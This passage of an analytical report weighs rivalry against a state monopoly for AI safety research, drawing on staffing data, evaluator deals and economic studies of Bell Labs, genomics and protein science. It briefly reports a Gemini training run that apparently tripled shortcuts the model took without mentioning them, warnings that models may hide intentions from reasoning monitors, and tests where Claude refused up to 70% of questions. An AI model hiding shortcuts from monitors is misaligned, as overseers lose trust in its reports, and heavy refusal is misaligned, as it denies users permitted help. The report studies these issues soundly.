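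Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas argues that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company usually gains little from disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cites Google's transformer paper as the standard cautionary example. Google patented parts of the design, but nobody pays to use it.

### Staff and computing power

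Estimates of how many people work on safety depend heavily on who does the counting. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. According to the summary, the figure has no clear definition. Someone who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could count as safety staff or as product staff, and including such people might raise the total considerably.

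Computing power is even harder to measure, and the best-known figure is a promise. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the promise would cover only 2% of the new total.

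The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after it was formed. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received the share it was promised. A former researcher said in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August.

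Nobody outside OpenAI could check or enforce the pledge. A legislature could write a fixed share for safety into a state lab's budget and have auditors verify it, though it could also impose a minimum on private companies. Companies don't publish the figures needed to check Gan's assumption that racing labs devote 5% of their computing power to safety.

### What employees describe

The post *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) collects accounts of unpublished work from current and former staff at three companies. Calvin French-Owen, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company did more safety work than outsiders might guess, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. He added that OpenAI did not publish most of this work and should do more to share it.

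Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on scaling sparse autoencoders, said the company published most of its research on extreme risks, though he thought he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. His former colleague Steven Adler recalled meeting resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said approval had become harder to get, particularly for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. These accounts can all be true if OpenAI released most of its research on extreme risks, despite some internal resistance, and kept its day-to-day safeguards private.

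The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind made "strategic" papers on generative AI wait six months and required researchers to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models.

Anthropic's staff gave the most favourable account. One prominent employee said in late 2023 that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt the company commercially, although it did not publish everything. Another later said that researchers were generally very free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

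This collection is small and much of it is anonymous. The people quoted on Anthropic still worked there, while most of the critics of OpenAI and DeepMind had left, which could explain some of the contrast between the companies.

DeepMind's reported six-month embargo covered generative AI papers in general, and it is unclear how many safety papers it delayed. A delay of that length could matter a great deal for safety research. If a new generation of models arrives every six to twelve months, outsiders would read about a flaw when the affected model was halfway through its life or already obsolete.

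In the earlier example of five rivals with five approaches, the companies had to publish about 63% of their successes to equip every lab as often as a state lab with only three approaches did. French-Owen's account suggests that OpenAI publishes less than that, while Gao's suggests that it might publish more of the research that matters most for extreme risks. Neither man counted successes, so whether the companies meet that threshold is unknown.

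### Reasons to keep research private

Firms in many fields publish research to recruit scientists, learn from outsiders and earn trust, as *The field factor* notes, but publishing also gives away something they could have sold. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists several ways this conflict might affect AI safety research, along with some less strategic reasons for not publishing. The last column of the table adds a judgement about which of these would remain in a state monopoly lab.

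| Reason to withhold | How it works | In a state monopoly lab |
|---|---|---|
| Being the only safe company | Business customers pay for reliability, so a method that improves it is worth keeping | Mostly gone |
| Preparing for stricter law | A company that can already comply gains customers when the rules tighten | Gone |
| Waiting for public concern | The same paper earns more credit once people worry about AI | Weaker |
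| Protecting a capability advantage | Competitors could use the method to build stronger models | Remains, with foreign rivals |
| Cost | A company that publishes an expensive safeguard invites criticism for not using it | Remains |
| Bad publicity | An unsolved problem looks worse than no problem | Remains, perhaps stronger |
| Effort | Staff fix the next model before writing up the last one | Remains |
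| Preventing misuse | Details of a successful attack would help criminals | Remains |
| Protecting training data | Future models might learn bad behaviour by reading about it | Remains |
| Avoiding false alarms | Early results may turn out to be wrong | Remains |

According to the post, most unpublished work stays unpublished for mundane reasons such as lack of time. Much of it consists of small engineering improvements that nobody considers worth a paper, though together they may make a noticeable difference.

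Some secrecy is justified. If researchers find wording that gets a released model to help with a weapon, they should fix the model before they publish the wording. An interpretability result can also reveal how to make models more efficient, and publishing it would then speed up capabilities work everywhere. The researcher Alex Turner raised another concern, which he calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". A model trained on many claims that AIs deceive people may learn to predict that it will deceive people too. This is a weaker reason for secrecy, because developers can filter such texts out of the training data without keeping them from human readers.

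Companies often have both a good reason and a selfish one to withhold research. Holding back a method that would strengthen other people's models protects the public and the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive drove the decision. In Gan's model, fully publishing capability findings would end the race, but companies avoid doing so because they fear losing their lead. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests letting outside auditors see all of a lab's safety research under a confidentiality agreement and certify whether the lab shares enough.

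A state monopoly would remove the most commercial motives for withholding research, but a lab could still withhold findings to avoid embarrassment. A monopoly would also add official secrecy, though some government institutes do publish.

### Safety data as a competitive asset

When safety decides who gets to sell a product, companies can end up keeping safety knowledge to themselves, as they have with self-driving cars. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in that industry about why companies rarely share crash data, and *On closed-door AI safety research* summarises the results. Interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a private asset that gave their companies an edge. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to find a solution with it would also reach the market first. Some also worried that the way a company stored and labelled its data would reveal how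 its machine learning systems worked.

The interviews are about crash records, which resemble an AI company's incident reports more than its training methods. Regulators require carmakers to show that driverless vehicles are safe before putting them on the road, while AI companies can usually release a chatbot without such proof.

If governments begin to require proof that an AI model is safe before its release, each company's safety knowledge will become more valuable to it, and the company will have more reason to keep it secret. A government that required such proof from rival labs would probably also need to make them share incident data and safety methods.

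### What rivals share

Despite these motives, the companies have shared some important findings. In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or another model can check it for signs of bad intentions. The group warned that this advantage was fragile, because training that rewards reasoning for looking good may teach a model to hide its intentions. They urged developers to track how well people could still monitor their models.

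*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Other developers can now avoid the same mistake. The disclosure is evidence that companies sometimes publish embarrassing results, although this result also supported Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

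In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models seldom invented facts but refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that such exchanges can expose blind spots that an individual lab would miss. A single lab could have one team test another's model, but both teams would probably have the same habits. The exercise was a pilot, however, and it covered models that customers were already using, so it could not catch problems before release.

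Companies exchange information more regularly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Felstead. A March 2025 agreement commits companies to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability. *On closed-door AI safety research* welcomes the agreement but notes that its public description doesn't mention alignment or control methods. The forum has released few details of how the exchange works, so outsiders can't tell how often it has changed what a company does.

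These examples mostly involve warnings and test results. In 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind went further and published detailed accounts of how they had trained their assistants. Strauss and colleagues report that companies now keep more of their findings internal, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study that found the industry withholding key information. If that trend continues, how openly companies shared their methods in the early 2020s will be a poor guide to what rivals do later.

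### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could make up for some of this secrecy if companies let them in and let them publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), experts responded with a letter, backed by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the companies.

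In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry secrets to rivals. Another person said that the information a lab considers crucial intellectual property may be the same information people need to judge a model's risk.

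One proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but prevent the people with the deepest access from comparing two companies' models. Competition is clearly the reason for such a rule. A state monopoly lab would have no domestic rivals, though it might keep evaluators out for national security reasons.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had demanded strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports,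 and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

The agreements that followed were more generous than the reported demands. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

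METR now works inside both companies, so neither agreement seems to have kept it out of the other company. The rival chief executives made public commitments within days of each other, which probably made it harder for either company to insist on full control. This is roughly how a race to the top would work. But both companies chose their own evaluators and agreed the terms privately, and a company that grants access voluntarily can later withdraw it.

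### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead identifies four concerns this might raise for cooperation on safety: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets, and exchanging commercially sensitive information. A joint pause carries the most legal risk, because the companies would be agreeing to hold back a product. Agreeing that each company will work on a different safety problem could look like dividing a market. Testing each other's unreleased models could reveal what a competitor plans to sell and when.

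Such cooperation may well be legal, but companies can't be sure. From 2000 to 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines recognising that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to say what kinds of safety coordination the law permits. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating, even when the cooperation would do good and the fear is unfounded.

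Nobody knows how much research this has prevented, but it hasn't stopped the companies from meeting. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a joint standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September 2026. The White House accord later that month also provides for regular meetings.

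Antitrust law also can't explain most of the withholding, because a company doesn't need an agreement with anyone to publish a paper. It matters more for work that rivals must do together, such as pooling computing power for safety tests or pausing at the same threshold. A state monopoly would remove this legal obstacle because it would have no competitors. Felstead proposes smaller changes, including clearer guidance and legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing.

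### Whether rivalry raises or lowers commitments

The most detailed comparison of company promises is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appears twice a year. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June. The table shows the five American companies.

| Company | Overall grade | Winter 2025 | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
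|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ | C− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | D | F |

All five companies scored higher on sharing information than on existential safety, which covers plans to keep control of highly advanced AI. One would expect this if companies competed mainly over their reputations, because disclosure takes little effort and is easy for outsiders to notice. But grades also vary widely between companies. Anthropic and xAI compete in the same market and got very different grades, so the priorities of a company's leaders must matter as well as competitive pressure.

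The worst finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The panel concluded that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom, and one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry.

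This is unusually direct evidence that competition weakens commitments, because the companies' own policies take competitors' actions into account. The evidence mainly concerns whether labs use safety methods in time, but these policies may affect research too, since a company that can continue whenever a rival does has less reason to fund work on the missing safeguard.

Some commitments improved, with several companies publishing fuller safety frameworks and Meta rising two places in the ranking. The Future of Life Institute links the new frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so regulation may have contributed more to the improvement than competition between companies over safety.

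The grades warrant some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the method penalises firms that release their models for others to adapt. The summer edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which might explain part of any drop in a company's overall grade. These caveats don't affect the finding about the pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

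In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three made their support conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. A state monopoly lab could meet the American part of that condition by itself, but it would still have no assurance that Chinese developers would stop.

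## Evidence on competition and secrecy from other fields of research

No frontier AI company has yet had to merge with its rivals or give away all its research, so the companies' records can't show what either change would do. Other fields have gone through similar changes. The US government opened a telephone monopoly's patents and later broke the monopoly up. A private firm restricted access to part of the human genome, and two world wars cut researchers off from one another's work. Economists have measured the effects by comparing the research affected by each event with similar research that wasn't.

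### A productive monopoly, opened and then broken up

Bell Labs shows that a monopoly can do excellent research. It was the research arm of the Bell System, a private company under government regulation that in 1956 controlled 98% of the facilities for long-distance calls in the United States and 85% of those for local calls. The Bell System bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on Bell Labs for research. Bell Labs' 6,000 staff in 1950 included four future Nobel laureates in physics, and its researchers produced the transistor, information theory, the solar cell and the Unix operating system.

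Bell's size helps explain this. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that nobody knew in 1925 which sciences would help with electrical communication. Bell funded basic research widely because it expected some part of the company to find a use for the results. A state lab could do the same. But in 1934 a federal investigation reported that Bell used only 4,225 of the inventions covered by the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled. That year one of its engineers developed an answering machine, which managers kept secret because they feared customers would make fewer calls if their conversations might be recorded.

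The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from Bell. The Department of Defense, which depended on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the company whole. A 1956 settlement did so, but required Bell to let almost anyone use its 7,820 existing patents for free. The settlement is therefore a rare test of the effects of making a monopoly share its patents without breaking it up.

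Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, as a sign that those companies had built on Bell's work. They compared Bell's patents with 70,180 others from the same years and technology classes that had been cited as often before the lawsuit. Relative to that group, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 over five years. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) puts the value of the extra patents at up to $5.8 billion.

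None of the increase came in telecommunications, the field where 42% of the patents were most likely to be used. Anyone could now build a telephone with Bell's technology, but Bell's operating companies would connect only telephones made by Western Electric.

The study's main weakness is that it relies on patent citations. Patent examiners add some of these, and many useful ideas never lead to a patent. The patents were public before 1956, so the 17% is the effect of letting people use knowledge they could already read, and ending actual secrecy might have a larger effect.

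The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and in 1982 Bell's parent company, AT&T, agreed to give up its local telephone companies. They became independent in 1984 and could buy equipment from anyone. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents by US inventors in fields where Bell had been active with patents in closely related fields where it had not. The two groups followed similar trends until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, patenting in Bell's fields was 19% higher than the comparison implied (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or 1,065 more patents a year. Spending on research and development in the industry also rose, so companies were probably inventing more, not just filing more patents.

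Patents also became more varied, as the number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent grew by about 9% relative to the comparison fields. This supports the argument that separate owners try more approaches, which the example of five labs and five approaches did not settle.

Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than Watzinger and Schnitzer expected based on similar companies, mainly IBM and Kodak. But they filed more patents that ranked in the top 10% for later citations, so Bell's best work does not seem to have suffered in those years. Other companies added far more patents than Bell lost. Watzinger and Schnitzer also estimate that oil-related patents rose by 15% after the 1911 break-up of the oil monopoly Standard Oil.

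Telecommunications might have boomed in the 1980s anyway, although the earlier similarity of the two groups makes this less likely. A larger problem for the comparison with AI is that the break-up left Bell Labs with AT&T instead of dividing it into competing laboratories. Bell lost the control over local networks that had kept other inventors out. The 19% is therefore a better measure of the harm from excluding outsiders than of the benefit of having several large labs. A state monopoly lab would exclude outsiders more completely than Bell did if nobody else could legally train a frontier model. The narrow monopoly that Forethought sketched, in which many companies adapt and sell the state's models, would exclude fewer outsiders.

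### Between monopoly and fierce competition

The Bell studies do not show whether five labs would do better than two. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied how innovation varied between monopoly and fierce competition, using patents British firms filed in the United States. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, a pattern economists call an inverted U.

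The explanation depends on how close the firms are in technology. When competition is fierce, two firms with equally good technology earn little, so each gains a lot by pulling ahead. A firm far behind tries less to innovate, because catching up would only bring it into the same fierce competition. As competition increases, more industries end up with a clear leader and discouraged followers. If this explanation applies to AI, rivalry should push labs with similar models to innovate but discourage a lab that has fallen behind.

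Innovation can also reduce competition, because a firm that innovates successfully may gain market power. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, by Griffith and Van Reenen, reviews the later research, which the inverted-U finding has strongly influenced. Economic models built since then produce an inverted U under some assumptions and other shapes under different ones. The inverted U is therefore a reason to doubt that more competition always helps, but it doesn't show how many AI labs would be best. It also concerns inventions that help firms compete for customers, so it probably applies better to RLHF than to interpretability.

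### Speed bought with quality

Scientists compete to be first as well as to sell products. The closest measurement of how the race to be first affects their work comes from structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit each structure in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, with objective measures of how well it fits the experimental data. Few other fields have such a measure of quality.

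Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used what scientists knew beforehand about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams than those at the 10th. Researchers also finished these high-ranked structures two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

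Promising proteins might be harder to study, so to separate difficulty from competition, Hill and Stein used about 4,200 structures from structural genomics groups, government-funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams care less about being first, and only 19% of their structures appear in a paper, compared with 83% for other researchers. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but less steeply than for other researchers. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition.

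| Promising structures compared with unpromising ones | Competing researchers | Part that Hill and Stein attribute to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Time from collecting data to depositing the structure | 2.5 months shorter | More than 4 months shorter |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

The time that Hill and Stein attribute to competition is larger than the raw difference because the government-funded teams spent longer on promising proteins. The main weakness of the comparison is that those teams chose their own proteins and tended to pick smaller and simpler ones, although adjusting for protein size barely changes the result.

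A survey experiment supports the same explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. Those who expected a rival also planned only about 3% fewer checks. Surveys in other sciences gave broadly similar results, but fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted completed them. What people say about an imaginary project also may not match what they do.

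Later teams eventually made up about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but where someone improved a structure, the best version appeared an average of 4.1 years after the first. Most improvements required a new experiment, and Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. A race can therefore produce a rough answer a few months early but leave anyone who needs a good one waiting for years. For example, about 35% of the competing researchers' structures missed a common resolution standard for drug design. Some of the later improvement may have come from better techniques that a careful first team would not have had.

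Even a mild penalty for losing a race can make people rush. Hill and Stein (2023) report in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although winners received more attention. AI companies compete for much larger rewards than these scientists did.

The government-funded teams are the closest equivalent to a state lab in these studies. On average, they deposited their structures a year sooner after collecting the data, partly because they did not wait to write a paper. They also did better work than competitors on promising proteins. Scientists can evidently release results quickly without competitive pressure if their employer makes release part of the job. But these teams worked alongside competing researchers rather than replacing them.

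### What it costs to close off knowledge

A government project and a private company with opposite rules on openness raced to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and, from 1996, posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera, a company formed in 1998, published a draft genome in 2001 and then used contracts to protect the genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could view Celera's data, but firms had to pay substantial fees for it and negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. Each gene became free to use once the public project had sequenced it too, which had happened for all of them by 2003.

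Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 genes that Celera had held with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications about their links to traits and diseases, while the others had 2.1. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

The main doubt is whether Celera's genes were less interesting to begin with, so Williams also checked whether research on a gene increased after Celera's control ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer attracted less research. She concludes that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. That is a large and lasting effect for a restriction of at most two years that everyone knew was temporary. Williams cites a similar result for DuPont's genetically engineered mice, where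 lifting restrictions raised citations to the affected papers by 20% to 40%.

Gene patents did not have the same effect. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and concluded that gene patents had, on average, made no important difference to later research. One possible reason is that patent holders have to disclose their inventions, whereas Celera controlled the data itself.

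Celera's entry probably also sped up the sequencing. The public project had planned to finish by 2005, but after Celera appeared it moved its target to 2003, which it met. It also decided to release a rough draft early instead of waiting for a near-perfect sequence. Many observers credited the competition. If they were right, Celera brought the whole genome forward by up to two years, while its restrictions affected only about 6% of genes. If those genes were typical, losing 20% to 30% of the research on them would reduce all later research on the genome by less than 2%. On these numbers, the race seems to have done more good than harm, though better technology might have brought the date forward anyway. A state monopoly lab would have no domestic competitor to speed it up.

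Starting in 1914, the First World War and the subsequent boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies interrupted the flow of research between countries. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. Peacetime citations could not have shown whether access to leading research makes scientists more productive because, as VoxEU's summary of the study points out, highly productive scientists may simply cite one another.

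After 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals, produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. According to Schwarz and his co-authors, productivity fell twice as much for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The comparison controls for wartime disruption that affected both groups equally, but it can't fully control for disruption that fell harder on fields with strong foreign ties.

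If AI safety works the same way, losing the best papers would hurt outside researchers more than losing many ordinary ones. Frontier companies publish a minority of safety papers, but other researchers cite those papers heavily. A state lab that classified this work could therefore harm outside research more than the number of lost papers would suggest.

Secrecy orders from the Second World War are a closer match for a classified AI project. The US Patent Office ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their work secret, and it lifted the orders en masse when the war ended. Gross, in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports that the affected firms moved their patenting into other fields until at least 1960, and that some stopped patenting for a time. The response was especially strong among firms outside the wartime research effort, according to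 Gross's summary of the paper. A classified AI project might likewise lose the interest of outside researchers, who can usually choose another subject.

Inventions that stayed secret for longer also attracted fewer later citations. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which draws on an earlier version of the study, reports a 15% difference in citations between secret patents filed in 1940 and 1945. Patents from the two years differ in other ways, including the technology of the time, so the figure is only a rough guide to the effect of secrecy.

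### When rivals use the results

Even without a secrecy order, firms may do less research when their competitors can benefit from it. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) linked 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 to the patents that cited them. Firms produced more research when they used it in their own inventions, and less when rivals used it. In the TopCoder contest, programmers likewise did less work when competitors could copy it immediately.

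Arora and colleagues add in a 2020 version that rivals' citations of a firm's research grew faster over the period than the firm's own citations of it. They suggest this may be connected with companies shifting money from research to development. The American Economic Association's *The risk of research* reports that only a fifth of the $337 billion that US businesses invested in research and development in 2018 went to research.

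This study does not examine a sudden event, so other differences between firms could explain part of the pattern. Publications are also an ambiguous measure, because a firm that publishes less may be doing less research or hiding more of it. If AI companies were hiding safety work, a government could require them to disclose it, but a disclosure rule would not help if they had never done the work. A single state lab would have no domestic rivals, so domestic competition would not give it a reason to neglect research.

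A state lab that publishes its research might still help outside companies less than its founders hoped. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) concludes that companies respond little or not at all to abstract advances in public science, but that people trained at universities help them innovate. RLHF also spread partly through researchers who changed employers. A monopoly could publish all its papers and still slow the spread of its methods if its staff had nowhere else to use them.

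### How the effects compare

| Event | What changed | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell break-up, 1984 | More competition | New patents in affected fields | 19% more |
| Standard Oil break-up, 1911 | More competition | New patents in affected fields | 15% more |
| Races in structural biology | More competition | Time to finish | About 20% less |
| Bell settlement, 1956 | More openness | Later patents that cite Bell's | 17% more |
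| Bell settlement, 1956 | More openness | New patents in affected fields | 25% more |
| Celera's contracts, 2001–2003 | Less openness | Later research and products | 20% to 30% less |
| Gene patents | Limits on use | Later research and products | No important effect |
| Wartime secrecy orders | Shorter secrecy | Later citations | 15% more |

The effects of openness are about as large as those of competition, but most rows in the table measure different things. The two Bell events are the fairest comparison, because Watzinger and his co-authors counted new patents in the affected fields both times. Opening Bell's patents raised that count by 25% in five years relative to similar fields, slightly more than the 19% increase that followed the break-up.

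As a rough calculation, suppose that rival labs produce 100 units of research, including a 19% gain from competition. Merging them into a state monopoly would remove that gain and leave 84 units. If the monopoly shared its results openly and this raised output by 17% to 25%, the total would be between 98 and 105. If it classified them and output fell by 20% to 30%, the total would be between 59 and 67. This calculation mixes different measures and doesn't account for the work that today's labs already publish. But it suggests that a monopoly's publication policy could matter at least as much as the loss of rivals.

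Openness and competition may also depend on each other. In telecommunications, free access to patents achieved very little while Bell controlled the market. Unlike a telephone maker, a university group criticising a safety method doesn't need customers, but it does need a model to test the method on. If a state lab published its methods but withheld its models, it might get as little from outsiders as Bell got from other telephone makers.

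Watzinger and Schnitzer found no fall in the average quality of patents after the Bell break-up, but researchers racing to publish produced worse protein structures. Safety research has some of both kinds of competition. Labs compete to sell reliable products, which customers test every day, and researchers compete for credit on questions where a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

### What makes AI safety research different

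Some safety research helps other labs build stronger models, as RLHF did, whereas a better protein structure does not make a competitor's product more dangerous. Both openness and competition can therefore speed up AI capabilities along with safety. Suppose a safety method needs five years of work and the models requiring it are six years away. If competition made both arrive 19% faster, the method would be ready after 4.2 years and the models after 5.0, so the margin would shrink from twelve months to about ten.

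Safety research also depends on a few very expensive models. Hill and Stein estimate that solving a typical protein structure again costs about $120,000, so another team can often afford to correct a rushed one. Celera's gene data became free because the public project could sequence the same genes itself. But few organisations can train a frontier model, and outsiders can't recreate what a company withholds. Secrecy could therefore do more damage in AI safety than it did in genetics. Mistakes would also be harder to correct in time. Structural biologists typically waited four years for the best version of a structure, and an AI model may be obsolete long before four years have passed.

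When a protein structure is poor, scientists lose money and drug developers lose time, but a poor safety test can let through a model that harms people who never chose to use it. None of the estimates for Bell, proteins or genes accounts for such harm, so a 19% gain in output is not necessarily a gain for the public. This danger can also justify some secrecy. Gross's wartime inventions are the only ones here that officials hid from an enemy. The secrecy orders impeded later innovation, but they also seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

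## The record of state laboratories on safety research

The American and Soviet governments each kept sole control of their country's nuclear weapons, and the Soviet state also designed, built, ran and regulated all of its civilian reactors. Later inquiries opened many of the files, which show when a state laboratory learned of a danger and when somebody acted on it. Researchers can therefore distinguish delays in discovering dangers from delays in acting on them.

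### One command, several methods

The Manhattan Project ran competing methods under one command. It enriched uranium in three ways and built reactors to make plutonium as an alternative. Its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, pursued two bomb designs in parallel. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) treats this as the original nuclear weapon design competition.

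The second design, implosion, became essential in 1944, when Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors would react too early in a bomb that fired one piece of material into another. A small group had already been working on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, and the laboratory reorganised around it. So one management can keep work going on an unfashionable approach, at least under conditions like these, when money was hardly a constraint and everyone feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

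The project also told each group only what it needed for its own job, and this nearly caused an accident. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making. Officers there knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were harmless. Los Alamos knew that water slows neutrons, so that a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction, but secrecy had kept this from the people handling the uranium. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed how the plant stored its material, and the army then had to let Feynman explain the danger.

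### A second weapons laboratory

In 1952 the government founded a rival to Los Alamos at Livermore, California. Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb, and a second team might also notice what the first had missed. According to the National Academies, Livermore had instructions to work on deliberately different designs. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the two laboratories, also describes an informal rule against duplication. A customer who pays both rivals can insist that they differ, which is one way to counter the herding in Dasgupta and Maskin's model.

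Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, which delighted scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who resented the newcomers. The government kept funding Livermore, and by 1955 its designs worked. The two laboratories went on to hold more than 50 formal design competitions. The most obvious result was much smaller warheads, which could fit on submarine-launched missiles. The effect on safety is harder to trace than this progress in capability.

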